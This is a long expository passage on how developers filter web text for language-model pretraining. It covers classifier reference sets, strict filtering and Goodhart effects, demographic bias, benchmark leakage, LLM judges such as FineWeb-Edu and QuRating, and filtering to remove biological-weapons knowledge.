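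The winning reference set combines questions and answers from Explain Like I'm Five, the Reddit forum described earlier, with 100,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers for training assistants. Li and colleagues paired each forum question with its highest-scoring answer, and required at least three comments and an answer score of at least 5. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes OpenHermes 2.5 as synthetic, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, generated most of its answers.

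So about half of the examples of "good" text were largely machine-written. Li and colleagues had left web pages from 2023 onward out of DCLM's pool to avoid large amounts of text from language models, but their classifier then selected older pages that resembled GPT-4's writing. Those pages were still almost all written by people, because they dated from before 2023. On a crawl from 2026, the same classifier might well score machine-written pages higher than human-written ones.

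Other projects have had success with machine-written examples. Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *GneissWeb*, trained a fastText classifier on 190,000 synthetic textbooks, stories and articles, plus 10,000 web pages that a language model had rated highly. They used it alongside DCLM's classifier and several other filters. The resulting dataset raised average benchmark scores by 2.7 points over FineWeb, though this gain came from the whole set of filters. Messmer and colleagues got nearly their best results using only the Aya Collection, which they describe as AI-generated and without any guarantee of quality. That collection did slightly better than a smaller set of human-written examples.

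Human-made sets can fail if they are small or narrow. One of Messmer and colleagues' reference sets consisted of real exam questions, and its German part was mostly about driving licenses. Filtering with this set gave worse results than not filtering. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) also found that results varied with which positive examples from a set were used to train the classifier, and that using all the available ones helped only moderately.

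Questions and answers probably work well as reference text because most benchmarks consist of questions. Nait Saada and colleagues tested an extreme case by using ARC-Easy, the set of grade-school science questions, as the reference set. It led to higher scores on ARC-Easy than any of their other reference sets. Xie and colleagues gave models extra training on text selected for one task and found that they scored worse when tested on another. The worst choice of text for each task lowered the average score by 6%.

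When Li and colleagues removed the overlaps they could detect with MMLU and another benchmark, scores on both rose slightly, so DCLM's classifier did not necessarily just find copies of the test questions. It may instead have found pages that explain things directly, which would be useful well beyond benchmarks. People's ratings of documents did not help predict which filter would work best.

### Adding the trusted sources back

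Many developers mix trusted sources into their filtered web text, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. In the mixing test described earlier, adding trusted sources raised the score of C4 by 2.2 points and that of RefinedWeb, a more carefully cleaned web dataset, by 1.4, but lowered the score of DCLM's own filtered set by 1.2.

Li and colleagues tested whether the trusted sources also needed filtering. They ran DCLM's classifier on four of them and added only the highest-scoring documents to DCLM's data, one source at a time. None of the additions improved on the 31.7 that DCLM's data scored alone. The score was 31.5 with scientific papers, 31.0 with Wikipedia, 30.6 with books and 30.0 with code. The drop for papers is too small to mean anything.

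These results apply mainly to the skills the 22 tasks measure, such as reading comprehension and common sense. Li and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on DCLM's data are weaker at programming and mathematics. For their largest model, they added separate collections of code and mathematical text.

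## What these classifiers select in practice

Benchmark scores show which classifiers produce better training sets, but not what kind of text those classifiers select. Nait Saada and colleagues found that as the filter gets stricter, a model trained on the filtered text often gets worse at predicting the reference set, even while its benchmark scores rise. This conflicts with the usual assumption among developers that the filtered text resembles the reference set because the classifier learned to recognize that set. If it did, stricter filtering should make the model better at predicting the reference set.

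### Better answers, worse predictions

They used RedPajama-V2, a web pool of 32 trillion tokens, and trained a classifier for each of several reference sets. With each classifier, they kept progressively smaller shares of the top-scoring text and trained a 350-million-parameter model on 8 billion tokens from each share. Every share was large enough to train on without repeating text, so a shortage of data cannot explain the results. Most of the tests used ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, because even small models do better than chance on it.

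| Reference set | Contents | ARC-Easy accuracy as the filter tightens | Prediction of the reference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOrca | 3 million instructions with answers from GPT models | rises | improves, then worsens |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and Explain Like I'm Five | 240,000 mostly machine-written examples, 325,000 Reddit documents | rises | improves, then worsens |
| KnowledgePile | 1 million documents retrieved from public text collections | rises | improves, then worsens |
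| OpenWebMath | 6.3 million mathematical web pages | rises, then dips | improves, then worsens |
| ARC-Easy | 2,250 science questions | rises | keeps improving |

With OpenOrca or KnowledgePile as the reference set, the strictest filters produced models that predicted that set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool did. Only ARC-Easy fit the usual assumption, and in that case the reference set was also the benchmark.

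A model's loss on the reference set indicates how far the filtered text is from it. If the model learned the filtered text perfectly, its loss would be

$$H(D_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(D_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, D_{\text{filtered}}).$$

The term $H$ is the unpredictability of the reference set, which no filter can change. The KL divergence measures how badly the filtered text represents the reference set, and is zero only if the two have the same distribution. A rising loss therefore means the filtered text is moving away from the reference set. Real models don't learn perfectly, so this evidence is indirect, but imperfect learning alone seems unlikely to produce the pattern.

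*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) also reports that filtering made models better at answering questions but worse at predicting text. It compares DCLM's classifier with FineWeb-Edu's, which was trained on a language model's ratings of educational value instead of a reference set. Each model had a billion parameters and was trained on 29 billion tokens. DCLM's filter raised average accuracy on nine tasks from 51.6% to 55.1%, and FineWeb-Edu's raised it to 54.2%. But perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) rose from 12.1 to 14.0 with DCLM's filter and to 14.7 with FineWeb-Edu's.

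### The part of the reference set that disappears

Nait Saada and colleagues explain the split with the likelihood ratio $r(x)$, which compares how common a document is in the reference set and in the pool. A strict filter keeps only pool documents whose ratio is at least some cutoff $\tau$. Since $p_{\text{pool}}(x) = p_{\text{ref}}(x)/r(x)$, the filtered text has the distribution

$$p_{\text{filtered}}(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbf{1}[r(x) \ge \tau]\,\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{r(x)}.$$

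The bracket equals 1 if the document passes the cutoff and 0 if it doesn't, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula describes a reweighted reference set in which everything below the cutoff has zero weight, so it excludes any kind of reference document that is also common in the pool.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that the reference set and the pool both contain three kinds of text:

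| Kind of text | Share of reference set | Share of pool | Ratio | Share after keeping top 10% | Share after keeping top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 45% | 90% | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Explanations | 36% | 9% | 4 | 90% | 0% |
| Worked answers | 19% | 1% | 19 | 10% | 100% |

The top 10% contains no ordinary prose, which makes up almost half of the reference set. The top 1% also excludes the explanations, so it lacks the kinds of text that make up 81% of the reference set. A model trained on the top 1% will predict the reference set badly as a whole, but may do very well on a benchmark of questions with worked answers.

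To test this account, Nait Saada and colleagues sorted KnowledgePile by classifier score and divided it into ten equal parts. They measured how well models trained on filtered web text predicted each part. As the filter tightened, the loss on the top-scoring tenth kept falling, while the loss on the bottom-scoring tenth rose sharply. The average loss over all ten parts fell and then rose, which reproduces the original puzzle.

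The top-scoring parts were also closer to ARC-Easy, as measured by the average position of each part's documents in a neural network's feature space. In another test, the researchers further trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on either the top tenth of KnowledgePile or the whole collection, using the same number of tokens. Only the top tenth improved the model's ARC-Easy score.

These tests are good evidence that the filter drops part of the reference set, but weaker evidence that the dropped part is bad, because they show only that it is less like the benchmarks. Nait Saada and colleagues argue that reference documents resembling the pool are probably of lower quality, since the pool is so noisy. But a careful news report also resembles the pool, because the web has a lot of news.

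### Filtering twice

If the filter improves on the reference set, a developer might do better training on filtered web text than on the reference set, even if the reference set were large enough to train on. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this with a very large reference set, which they built by training a classifier on OpenOrca and keeping the top 20% of the pool. They then trained a second classifier on this new reference set and kept the top 1% of the result. A model trained on that 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained directly on the new reference set under the same conditions. They don't name the benchmark next to these figures, but it was probably ARC-Easy.

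The 50.1% model learned from web text that had passed a fairly loose filter, not from a library that people had curated. The comparison is therefore partly between a loose filter and a strict one, and the earlier tests showed that stricter filters raise ARC-Easy scores. Nait Saada and colleagues don't report what happens if the original OpenOrca classifier keeps only the top 1%, so it is unclear whether filtering twice was better than filtering strictly once.

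Of the six reference sets, two consisted mainly of answers from language models, two came largely from the web, one was a Reddit forum and one was a benchmark. None was Wikipedia or a collection of books, so the result cannot show whether filtered web text would beat, say, the Harvard books. The nearest comparison is between talkie, the model trained on pre-1931 text, and its modern twin, but the age of the books and the scanning errors could explain much of the twin's better knowledge.

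### Clean text and dirty text

Nait Saada and colleagues also asked whether classifier scores meet their data-conditioning definition of quality. Under this definition, training on clean text prepares a model for dirty text at least as well as training on dirty text does.

They first tried the definition on text whose quality they controlled. They shuffled the tokens in varying fractions of RedPajama documents, producing datasets from entirely intact to entirely shuffled. In most comparisons, a model trained on less-shuffled text predicted more-shuffled text better than a model trained on that more-shuffled text did. Entirely intact text was the exception, presumably because a model that has never seen a shuffled document predicts one very poorly. The definition therefore ranked the datasets almost as expected.

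Scores from the OpenOrca classifier failed the same test, since models trained on higher-scoring text did not generally predict lower-scoring text better. The researchers then divided the pool into separate bands by score. Models trained on some of the middle bands predicted the top 5% better than a model trained on the top 5%, and did the same for the bottom 30%. By this definition, some average-scoring text was better than the text the filter ranked highest. Nait Saada and colleagues suggest that the average-scoring text may be more varied.

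The failure likely occurs because a high score depends more on the kind of text than on whether the text is damaged. Intact and shuffled sentences contain the same words, so training on one helps with the other. Science explanations and hotel listings have much less in common, even if both are perfectly written.

This is a stronger objection to calling the score "quality" than to using the filter. A developer may not care whether a model can predict hotel listings, and a model trained on text from a filter that fails the test can still answer more questions correctly. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that this kind of filtering should be seen only as a way to align training data with benchmarks. They also recommend using it to remove bad text on a large scale, not to extract a tiny "golden" subset. That advice fits the conditioning results but is harder to reconcile with their ARC-Easy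 scores, which mostly kept rising as the filter became stricter.

The shuffling results changed little across models with between 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, so a developer could run such a test on a small model before training a large one. However, the advantage of clean text shrank as the models trained on more data, as expected from a definition that depends on imperfect learning.

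### Subjects, formats and test questions

Wettig and colleagues examined which web pages the filters kept. They defined 24 topics and 24 formats, had a large language model label a sample of pages, and trained small classifiers to label the rest. Both DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's filters increased the share of text about politics, health, history, and science and technology. They also increased the share of encyclopedic articles, tutorials, academic writing, and question-and-answer pages.

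Some of the benefit of filtering might come from this change in the mixture. To test this, Wettig and colleagues copied each filter's proportions of topics and formats but picked pages at random within each combination. This recovered 84% of FineWeb-Edu's gain in average accuracy, but only 35% of DCLM's. At least on these benchmarks, most of the benefit of FineWeb-Edu's classifier therefore comes from changing the mix of topics and formats. More of the benefit of DCLM's classifier comes from choosing particular pages within them.

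The best mixture depends on the benchmark. Wettig and colleagues found that more text on science and technology helped with MMLU's exam questions, while tutorials and pages about homes, hobbies and fashion helped with HellaSwag's everyday scenes. FineWeb-Edu's filter raised the MMLU score from 30.3% to 34.3% but lowered the HellaSwag score from 57.5% to 56.0%.

The two classifiers also differ in which websites they select from. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), which describes a filtered web dataset, compared the pages they rated highly in a 2021 crawl. Only 368 web domains were in the top 1,000 for both classifiers.

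A filter that selects benchmark-like text may also select the benchmarks themselves. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French language models, tested this by hiding 35 test questions with their answers among 99,965 web documents. DCLM's classifier ranked every hidden question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. If a developer keeps only that 5%, a leaked question's share of the text becomes 20 times larger. *Gaperon* also searched the training data of OLMo, a series of open models, and found exact matches for 24% of MMLU questions in the data for OLMo 2, which used DCLM's filter, and for 1% in the data for the first OLMo. However, the datasets differed in other ways, and some matches were generic questions such as "Which of the following statements is true?"

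The *Gaperon* classifier learned from ratings of accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, and it pushed the test questions up much less. But the *Gaperon* models did worse on benchmarks than many rivals. Leaked questions can't explain all of DCLM's advantage, since its scores held up when Li and colleagues removed the overlaps they could detect. Even so, a developer who compares filters by benchmark score will tend to favor those that let in more test material.

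Classifiers can learn features unrelated to content, such as length and formatting. Nait Saada and colleagues found that the classifier trained on OpenOrca, whose texts are shorter than typical web pages, gave short documents higher scores. Changing the lengths of the OpenOrca examples did not fix this, but using shorter pool documents as negative examples did. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) found that reformatting pages in the style of Wikipedia reversed the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decision on about 7% of them.

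### School newspapers, news sites and prizewinning plays

People differ in what they write about and how, so a filter that favors some subjects and styles also favors some writers. In the classic study of this effect, Gururangan and colleagues applied their copy of GPT-3's filter to 910,000 articles from 2010 to 2019 in the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers suit this purpose because they cover similar matters across the country, and each school's location can be matched to public data on income, education and population.

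The filter gave school articles lower scores than professional news, as one would expect from its reference set of Wikipedia, books and popular web pages. Among opinion articles, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher on average than one about food, and one about sports scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5.

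Gururangan and colleagues then averaged the scores for each of 968 schools and used a regression to separate the effects of local conditions. Each of these differences went with an average score about 1 percentage point higher:

- a county population that was 14 percentage points more urban
- a share of adults with college degrees that was 17 percentage points higher
- home values that were twice as high
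- a school with four times as many students

These effects are small individually but add up. By the regression's estimates, a school in an entirely urban county would score about 11 points higher than one in an entirely rural county if home values in its area were also four times as high and the share of college graduates was 34 percentage points higher. A developer who uses a cutoff would then keep fewer articles from the rural school, although nobody intended to exclude rural students.

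Together, the factors in the regression explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The sample was not random, because it included only newspapers that used a particular website template. Gururangan and colleagues had no independent ratings of the school articles, so they could not tell whether articles from richer areas were better written or just closer to the style of professional news.

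The researchers had independent ratings for other kinds of writing, and the filter's scores mostly did not match them. They compared about 9,900 articles from news sites that fact-checkers rated reliable with 7,700 from sites rated unreliable, and found no significant difference in the distribution of scores. With that many articles, a large difference would have been hard to miss. The filter therefore offers little protection against false news that is written like real news, which is consistent with its reliance on counts of words and word pairs.

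They also scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The correlation between the filter's scores and the examiners' grades was only 0.12. The filter's scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, a question that led people to write about personal experiences, scored much lower than essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are.

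Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than nonfiction and novels. They even scored lower than fan fiction. Gururangan and colleagues point out that prizes, exam grades and fact-checkers' ratings also have biases. They conclude that no collection of text is right for every purpose, so developers should say what they selected and why.

### Goodhart's law

Benchmark scores rose and then fell as filtering became stricter, which Gao describes as a case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when people use them for control. For instance, a classifier's score might track quality in an ordinary sample of web pages but do so much less closely among the few pages with the highest scores, so a developer who relies on it too heavily can be misled.

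Gao points specifically to "regressional" Goodhart effects, which come from noise in the measure. Suppose a document's score $s$ is its true quality $q$ plus an unrelated error $e$, and that both follow bell curves centered on zero. Then the average quality of documents with a given score is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s,$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of quality and error. If the two variances are equal, documents that score 4 have an average quality of only 2. The rest of their score is luck, such as happening to contain phrases that are common in the reference set.

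However, this simple model cannot explain a fall in benchmark scores. In this model, average quality still rises with the classifier score, only more slowly, so a stricter filter would bring smaller gains but never losses. Benchmark scores can fall only if something changes at the highest classifier scores, or if the training set loses something necessary.

Gao's other experiment suggests that strict filtering disproportionately removes text resembling books and medical abstracts. He trained a separate classifier to distinguish books from the filter's reference set, pages linked on Reddit, and used it to measure how much of the filtered text resembled books. That share stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then fell sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even sooner. If the filter favored good writing in general, stricter filtering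 should have raised the share of book-like text, because junk looks nothing like a book.

The benchmarks did not all peak at the same strictness, which is what one would expect if each depends on different kinds of text. The strictest filter was best for almost none of them. GPT-3's filter was even stricter, discarding about 98.7% of its documents, but it used a different reference set, so Gao's results do not show that it was too strict.

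Gao tested only one classifier and acknowledges that the effect may not occur with others. Nait Saada and colleagues' results suggest that this caution was justified, since ARC-Easy accuracy generally kept rising as filtering became stricter with four of their five classifiers. The exception was the classifier based on OpenWebMath, probably because its narrow subject matter made the strictest selections too specialized. Three of the other four reference sets contained many questions with answers, as ARC-Easy does. Strict filtering seems safest when the reference set resembles the benchmark, but a benchmark that resembles the reference set is a poor test of what the filter discarded.

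### Ordinary conversation

Online discussion is a likely candidate for such losses because it is informal and rarely meant to teach. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, collected YouTube comments from mid-2018 to mid-2019, before language models could have written many of them. They joined short comments into documents of roughly 200 words and scored these with two NVIDIA classifiers, one for general quality and one for educational value.

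Human comments and language models' imitations of them both received low educational scores. The machine-written comments clustered in the middle category for general quality, while the human ones were more spread out. Tripto and colleagues conclude that standard filters favor "structured, knowledge-rich text" and leave social discussion underrepresented.

This was a side result in a study of how to generate varied comments, and the test was somewhat artificial. Several strangers' reactions to a phone review don't form a coherent document, so a low score may partly reflect how the researchers combined them. A joke about a phone also deserves a low educational score. But a model trained only on high-scoring text would get fewer examples of people joking, arguing and changing the subject.

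Filters differ in how much of this text they remove. Wettig and colleagues found that DCLM's classifier kept far more comment sections and creative writing than FineWeb-Edu's, and more pages about games and entertainment. The Reddit answers in DCLM's reference set may partly explain this. But DCLM's classifier also misjudges some kinds of text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of quality classifiers on hand-picked documents, including well-written ones on taboo subjects. DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's classifiers both did worse than two that the Beam developers had trained, though the developers had also designed the test.

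## Large language models as judges of documents

A developer who has no suitable reference set can describe good text and prompt a large language model to judge documents by that description. AskLLM, one of the filters in DCLM's comparison, does this for every document, but most developers save money by training a small model to copy a large one's ratings of a sample. Meta built filters for Llama 3 this way, using Llama 2, but did not release them. The best-documented example is FineWeb-Edu.

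### How FineWeb-Edu rates a page

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, took 460,000 random web pages from a single crawl and had Llama 3 70B score each from 0 to 5 for educational value. The prompt builds the score one point at a time:

- The first point is for some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements.
- The second is for content that bears on education but is superficial, disorganized or mixed with other material.
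- The third is for a coherent page that introduces key concepts from school curricula.
- The fourth is for something like a textbook chapter, clearly written and not too advanced for grade school.
- The fifth is for a page "perfectly suited for teaching" at that level, with no complex content.

The model had to justify its total score in up to 100 words before giving it. Penedo and colleagues kept the criteria at school level so that the model would not favor highly technical pages, such as research paper abstracts. *FineWeb*, a longer account by Hugging Face, the company that built the dataset, reports that the team also tried two other models and a jury of all three, but found that Llama alone gave the most reliable results.

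The copy uses an existing network with 110 million parameters to turn the text into a list of numbers, and a linear formula to turn those numbers into a score. The network accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 380 words. Penedo and colleagues trained only the formula, using 410,000 of Llama's ratings, and checked it on the other 50,000.

They kept pages that scored at least 3 after rounding. On the 50,000 test pages, the copy's decisions had an F1 score of 82% when judged against Llama's. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of pages kept by the copy that Llama would also keep, with recall $R$, the share of pages Llama would keep that the copy finds:

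$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If precision and recall are both 82%, Llama would have rejected 18 of every 100 pages that the copy keeps.

Scoring FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours on H100 graphics processors, or $18,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. The filter removed 92% of the dataset, leaving the 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Penedo and colleagues then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each version. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, the set of school science questions that includes ARC-Easy, from 46% to 57%. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while those trained on the next-best open dataset needed about 300 billion.

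The threshold was a compromise, because Hugging Face found that thresholds above 3 raised scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning but considerably lowered them on HellaSwag and PIQA, another test of everyday common sense. The company also released a version with a threshold of 2, which has 5.4 trillion tokens.

### Teacher, copy and criteria

A page can get the wrong score for three reasons. The large model, or teacher, may misapply the criteria. The small model may fail to copy the teacher. The criteria themselves may describe something other than what the developer wants. Let $\hat{s}$ be the copy's score for a page and $s$ the teacher's. Let $c$ be the score from a perfect reader who applies the written criteria, and $u$ the score the page deserves for the developer's purpose. Then

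$$\hat{s} - u = \underbrace{(\hat{s} - s)}_{\text{copy}} + \underbrace{(s - c)}_{\text{teacher}} + \underbrace{(c - u)}_{\text{criteria}}.$$

The F1 of 82% measures only how well the copy reproduces Llama's judgments, so a copy with an F1 of 100% would still repeat all of Llama's mistakes. Benchmark scores reflect all three errors together, so they cannot show which one to fix.

FineWeb-Edu's prompt contains some errors in its criteria. None of its five points depends on whether the page is true. The 1910 medical textbook would lose points for being too advanced for children, but not for its advice on mercury. An excellent graduate textbook could not get full marks either, although a threshold of 3 lets some advanced pages through.

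The criteria may also explain much of the loss of ordinary conversation described earlier. On research papers from arXiv, an online archive, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a perplexity of 23, compared with 32 for a model trained on FineWeb. The FineWeb-Edu model did worse on tweets, with a perplexity of 575 compared with 247 on a collection in African American English, and 192 compared with 99 on a matching collection from white users. Llama may have applied the prompt correctly here, since tweets are of little use for teaching.

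### Comparing two texts at a time

Teachers often find it easier to say which of two essays is better than to grade each one, and the same seems to be true of language models. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, showed GPT-3.5 pairs of texts and asked which had the better writing style, more facts and trivia, or more educational value, or required more expertise to understand. (Wettig also led the study of topics and formats described earlier.)

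The researchers first ranked ten documents by writing style and had GPT-3.5 judge the same ten in two ways. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs, its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.79 with theirs, which means that it put about 90% of pairs in the same order as they did if there were no ties. When it graded each document from 1 to 10, the correlation was 0.61, or about 80% of pairs. Ten documents are very few, but the better result for pairwise comparison agrees with older research on human graders. On 1,600 pairs chosen for their clear differences, GPT-3.5 agreed with the researchers at least 92% of the time on every criterion.

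To get from comparisons to scores, Wettig and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a score such that

$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_B - s_A)}}.$$

GPT-3.5 judged 250,000 pairs of texts on each criterion, in both orders because its answer could depend on which text came first. A model with 1.3 billion parameters then learned to score documents one at a time, so that the differences between scores matched those judgments. Equal scores give each text a 50% chance of being judged better, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring text a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

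The researchers scored 260 billion tokens, selected 30 billion in various ways, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each selection. Taking only the documents with the most educational value was a failure. Average accuracy on ten tasks was 40.2%, compared with 45.0% for random selection. They did better by drawing documents at random with probabilities proportional to

$$e^{s/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ controls how much the score matters. They rescaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1, so with $\tau = 2$ a document one standard deviation above average was about 1.6 times as likely to be chosen as an average one. This mild preference raised accuracy to 46.7%.

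The strict selection probably failed because it was too narrow. Selecting only the documents with the most educational value raised perplexity on general text from 9.0 to 11.2, as did selecting only those with the least. It is still unclear why FineWeb-Edu gained from an equally strict cutoff, since the two projects used different teachers, corpora and benchmarks. A mistake by the teacher may also have contributed to the failure, as some texts rated highly for educational value were about schools and universities but did not teach anything.

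Writing style is a clear case of an error in the criteria. GPT-3.5 recognized good style reliably, and sampling by style slightly improved the prediction of general text, but average accuracy stayed at 45.0%, and a better teacher model or a better copy of it would not have helped.

Garrod and colleagues developed a successor, Edu-QuRating, in 2026, with GPT-4.1-mini as the teacher. They read the probabilities the model gave to the answers "A" and "B" instead of asking for a verdict many times and counting the answers. This cut the number of calls by a factor of 20. They ranked only pages that had already passed an earlier judge, FineWeb-Edu's filter.

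| | FineWeb-Edu | QuRating | Edu-QuRating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4.1-mini |
| Judgments for training the copy | 410,000 ratings | 250,000 pairs per criterion | 200,000 pairs per criterion |
| Parameters in the copy | 110 million | 1.3 billion | 4 billion |
| Agreement with the teacher | F1 of 82% | over 93% of pairs | 92% of pairs |
| Processor time for scoring | 6,000 hours for 15 trillion tokens | 514 hours for 260 billion tokens | 2,300 hours for 322 million documents |

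The agreement figures are not comparable across methods, because guessing would get half of the pairs right. The larger copies also need much more computation. QuRating took about five times as much processor time per token as FineWeb-Edu. At Edu-QuRating's speed, scoring DCLM's 200 billion documents would take about 1.4 million processor hours.

Garrod and colleagues kept documents that scored above the median on all three of factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure. This left 16% of the documents, slightly more than the 12.5% expected if the scores were unrelated. In models with a billion parameters, average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 38.1% to 39.0%. A model trained on data they had accidentally filtered with the wrong thresholds, stricter on structure and looser on the other two criteria, reached 39.6%. They trained each model only once, so luck could explain gains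 this small.

Unlike FineWeb-Edu's prompt, this system has a criterion for truth. However, the teacher receives only an excerpt of up to 512 tokens and a description of the criterion, so it judges facts from what it learned in training. Its copy then predicts that judgment from the text alone. Factual accuracy scores for preschool materials fell into two separate groups, perhaps because the copy marked down fairy tales. If so, it applied the criterion correctly, but the criterion makes little sense for fairy tales.

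### Combining several judges

Judges differ in which documents they rate highly, so a developer can combine several. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC* used two large models, Mixtral 8x22B and Nemotron-4 340B, to rate the same 460,000 pages that Llama had rated for FineWeb-Edu. The researchers trained a classifier to imitate each model's ratings and added DCLM's fastText classifier as a third. They used each classifier to sort the documents into 20 equal bands, then assigned each document the highest band it had received from any of the three.

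They chose the highest band instead of the average because good classifiers disagree so much. In one crawl from 2021, FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers together marked 11.4 million documents as high-quality but agreed on only 10% of them. Averaging would have put many of the others in a lower band.

The three classifiers together rated 25% of the text as high-quality, compared with 9% to 14% for each one alone. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained mostly on the selected text, averaged 59.4% on ten benchmarks with the combined classifiers and between 58.0% and 58.4% with each one alone. The main benefit of combining them was therefore to provide about twice as much text without reducing accuracy. This helps developers who would otherwise have to repeat the same pages many times in training.

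Taking the highest score also accumulates errors. If three classifiers each passed 5% of the bad documents and made their mistakes independently, 14% would get through at least one. But the two NVIDIA copies probably make some of the same mistakes, because they share a base network and similar instructions.

*Nemotron-CC* also tested whether higher bands were more useful. For each of the 20 bands, the researchers continued training a partly trained model on a mixture that drew about a third of its text from that band, then measured the model's accuracy on nine tasks. They used the results to group the bands into five quality levels. Unlike a comparison with a teacher, this test can catch errors in the criteria, but only if those errors affect benchmark results.

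### Changing the style but not the facts

If a judge measures educational value, rewriting a page in a different style without adding information should change its score only a little. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested this on 100,000 random pages from FineWeb. They told another language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, to rewrite each page in the style of Wikipedia, keeping every fact, adding none, and staying within 10% of the original length.

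| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that newly passed a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NVIDIA, trained on Mixtral's ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NVIDIA, trained on Nemotron's ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

These percentages come from the study's main text. The 7% given earlier for FineWeb-Edu's classifier comes from the abstract, so the classifier's figure is uncertain by about a percentage point. Either number is large for a filter that normally keeps about 8% of its dataset.

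One page was a chatty review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it. The rewritten version has a heading and refers to the reviewer as "the user", and its score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds up to a pass. The score of a blog post inviting readers to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. A page about a classroom exercise on binary code was already well organized, and its score barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.15. The average score rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined.

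The criteria may justify part of the rise. Under FineWeb-Edu's prompt, coherent, organized writing raises a page's score and irrelevant material lowers it, so a tidier page should score somewhat higher. But it is hard to see how any reading of the prompt could justify rating the tea review as nearly suitable for schools.

To find out whether the teacher's scores were also inaccurate, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students score 100 documents using FineWeb-Edu's prompt, with three students per document. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of the teacher, Llama 3.1 70B. This suggests that the teacher scores documents too high, and that the model trained to copy it learned some of this bias.

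However, 0.77 is not an estimate for ordinary web pages, because the researchers picked documents whose scores had changed the most after rewriting, which are the most likely to mislead a judge. Most web pages score low, but the researchers sampled evenly across Llama's scores, so their sample had a much larger share of high scores than the web does. Some of those high scores are mistakes, so human raters would tend to give lower scores than Llama even if Llama were right on average. The study also didn't compare Llama's ratings of the originals and the rewrites across all 100,000 pages, so it cannot show how much of the rise came from the teacher and how much from the copy.

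A language model did all the rewriting, so the classifiers may have been scoring machine-written prose in general higher, not Wikipedia's style in particular. That would be worse for a developer filtering a recent crawl, because the filter would raise the share of machine-written text in the training set. Someone who wanted a text to reach future models could also have it rewritten in this style before posting it.

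### Judging harm

Developers can use similar methods to find text to delete, such as instructions for making weapons, but the documents a filter misses then matter more. If 18 of every 100 pages in an educational dataset are mediocre, the model still learns from the other 82. But if a filter catches 90% of 100,000 documents about making a pathogen more dangerous, the remaining 10,000 may be enough for a model to learn from.

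The nonprofit research group EleutherAI tested such a filter with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and described it in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). A simple search flags any document that contains at least two of about 6,000 technical terms, roughly 10% of the data. A small classifier can then return the harmless documents to the training set. The researchers trained the classifier on labeled scientific papers and on examples written by Llama 3.3 70B, which supplied text instead of ratings. The main filtering run used no large model, and filtering added less than 1% to the total computation.

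EleutherAI trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. On WMDP-Bio, a test of about 1,200 questions on knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, the best filtered models scored close to chance, with little loss on general benchmarks. The most effective version removed every flagged document from the first 500 billion tokens and used the classifier only for the last 50 billion. Without the classifier, WMDP-Bio scores fell slightly further, but MMLU scores also fell slightly. Removing so many harmless documents did surprisingly little damage. EleutherAI concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

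Further training on 300 million tokens of papers on biological risks, meant to restore the missing knowledge, still left the filtered models scoring below the unfiltered model. But when the prompt included the abstract that contained the answer, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model, so filtering offers little protection if a model can look things up. The test may also overstate how much dangerous knowledge the filter removed, because its questions came from the same kind of papers that the classifier was trained to recognize.

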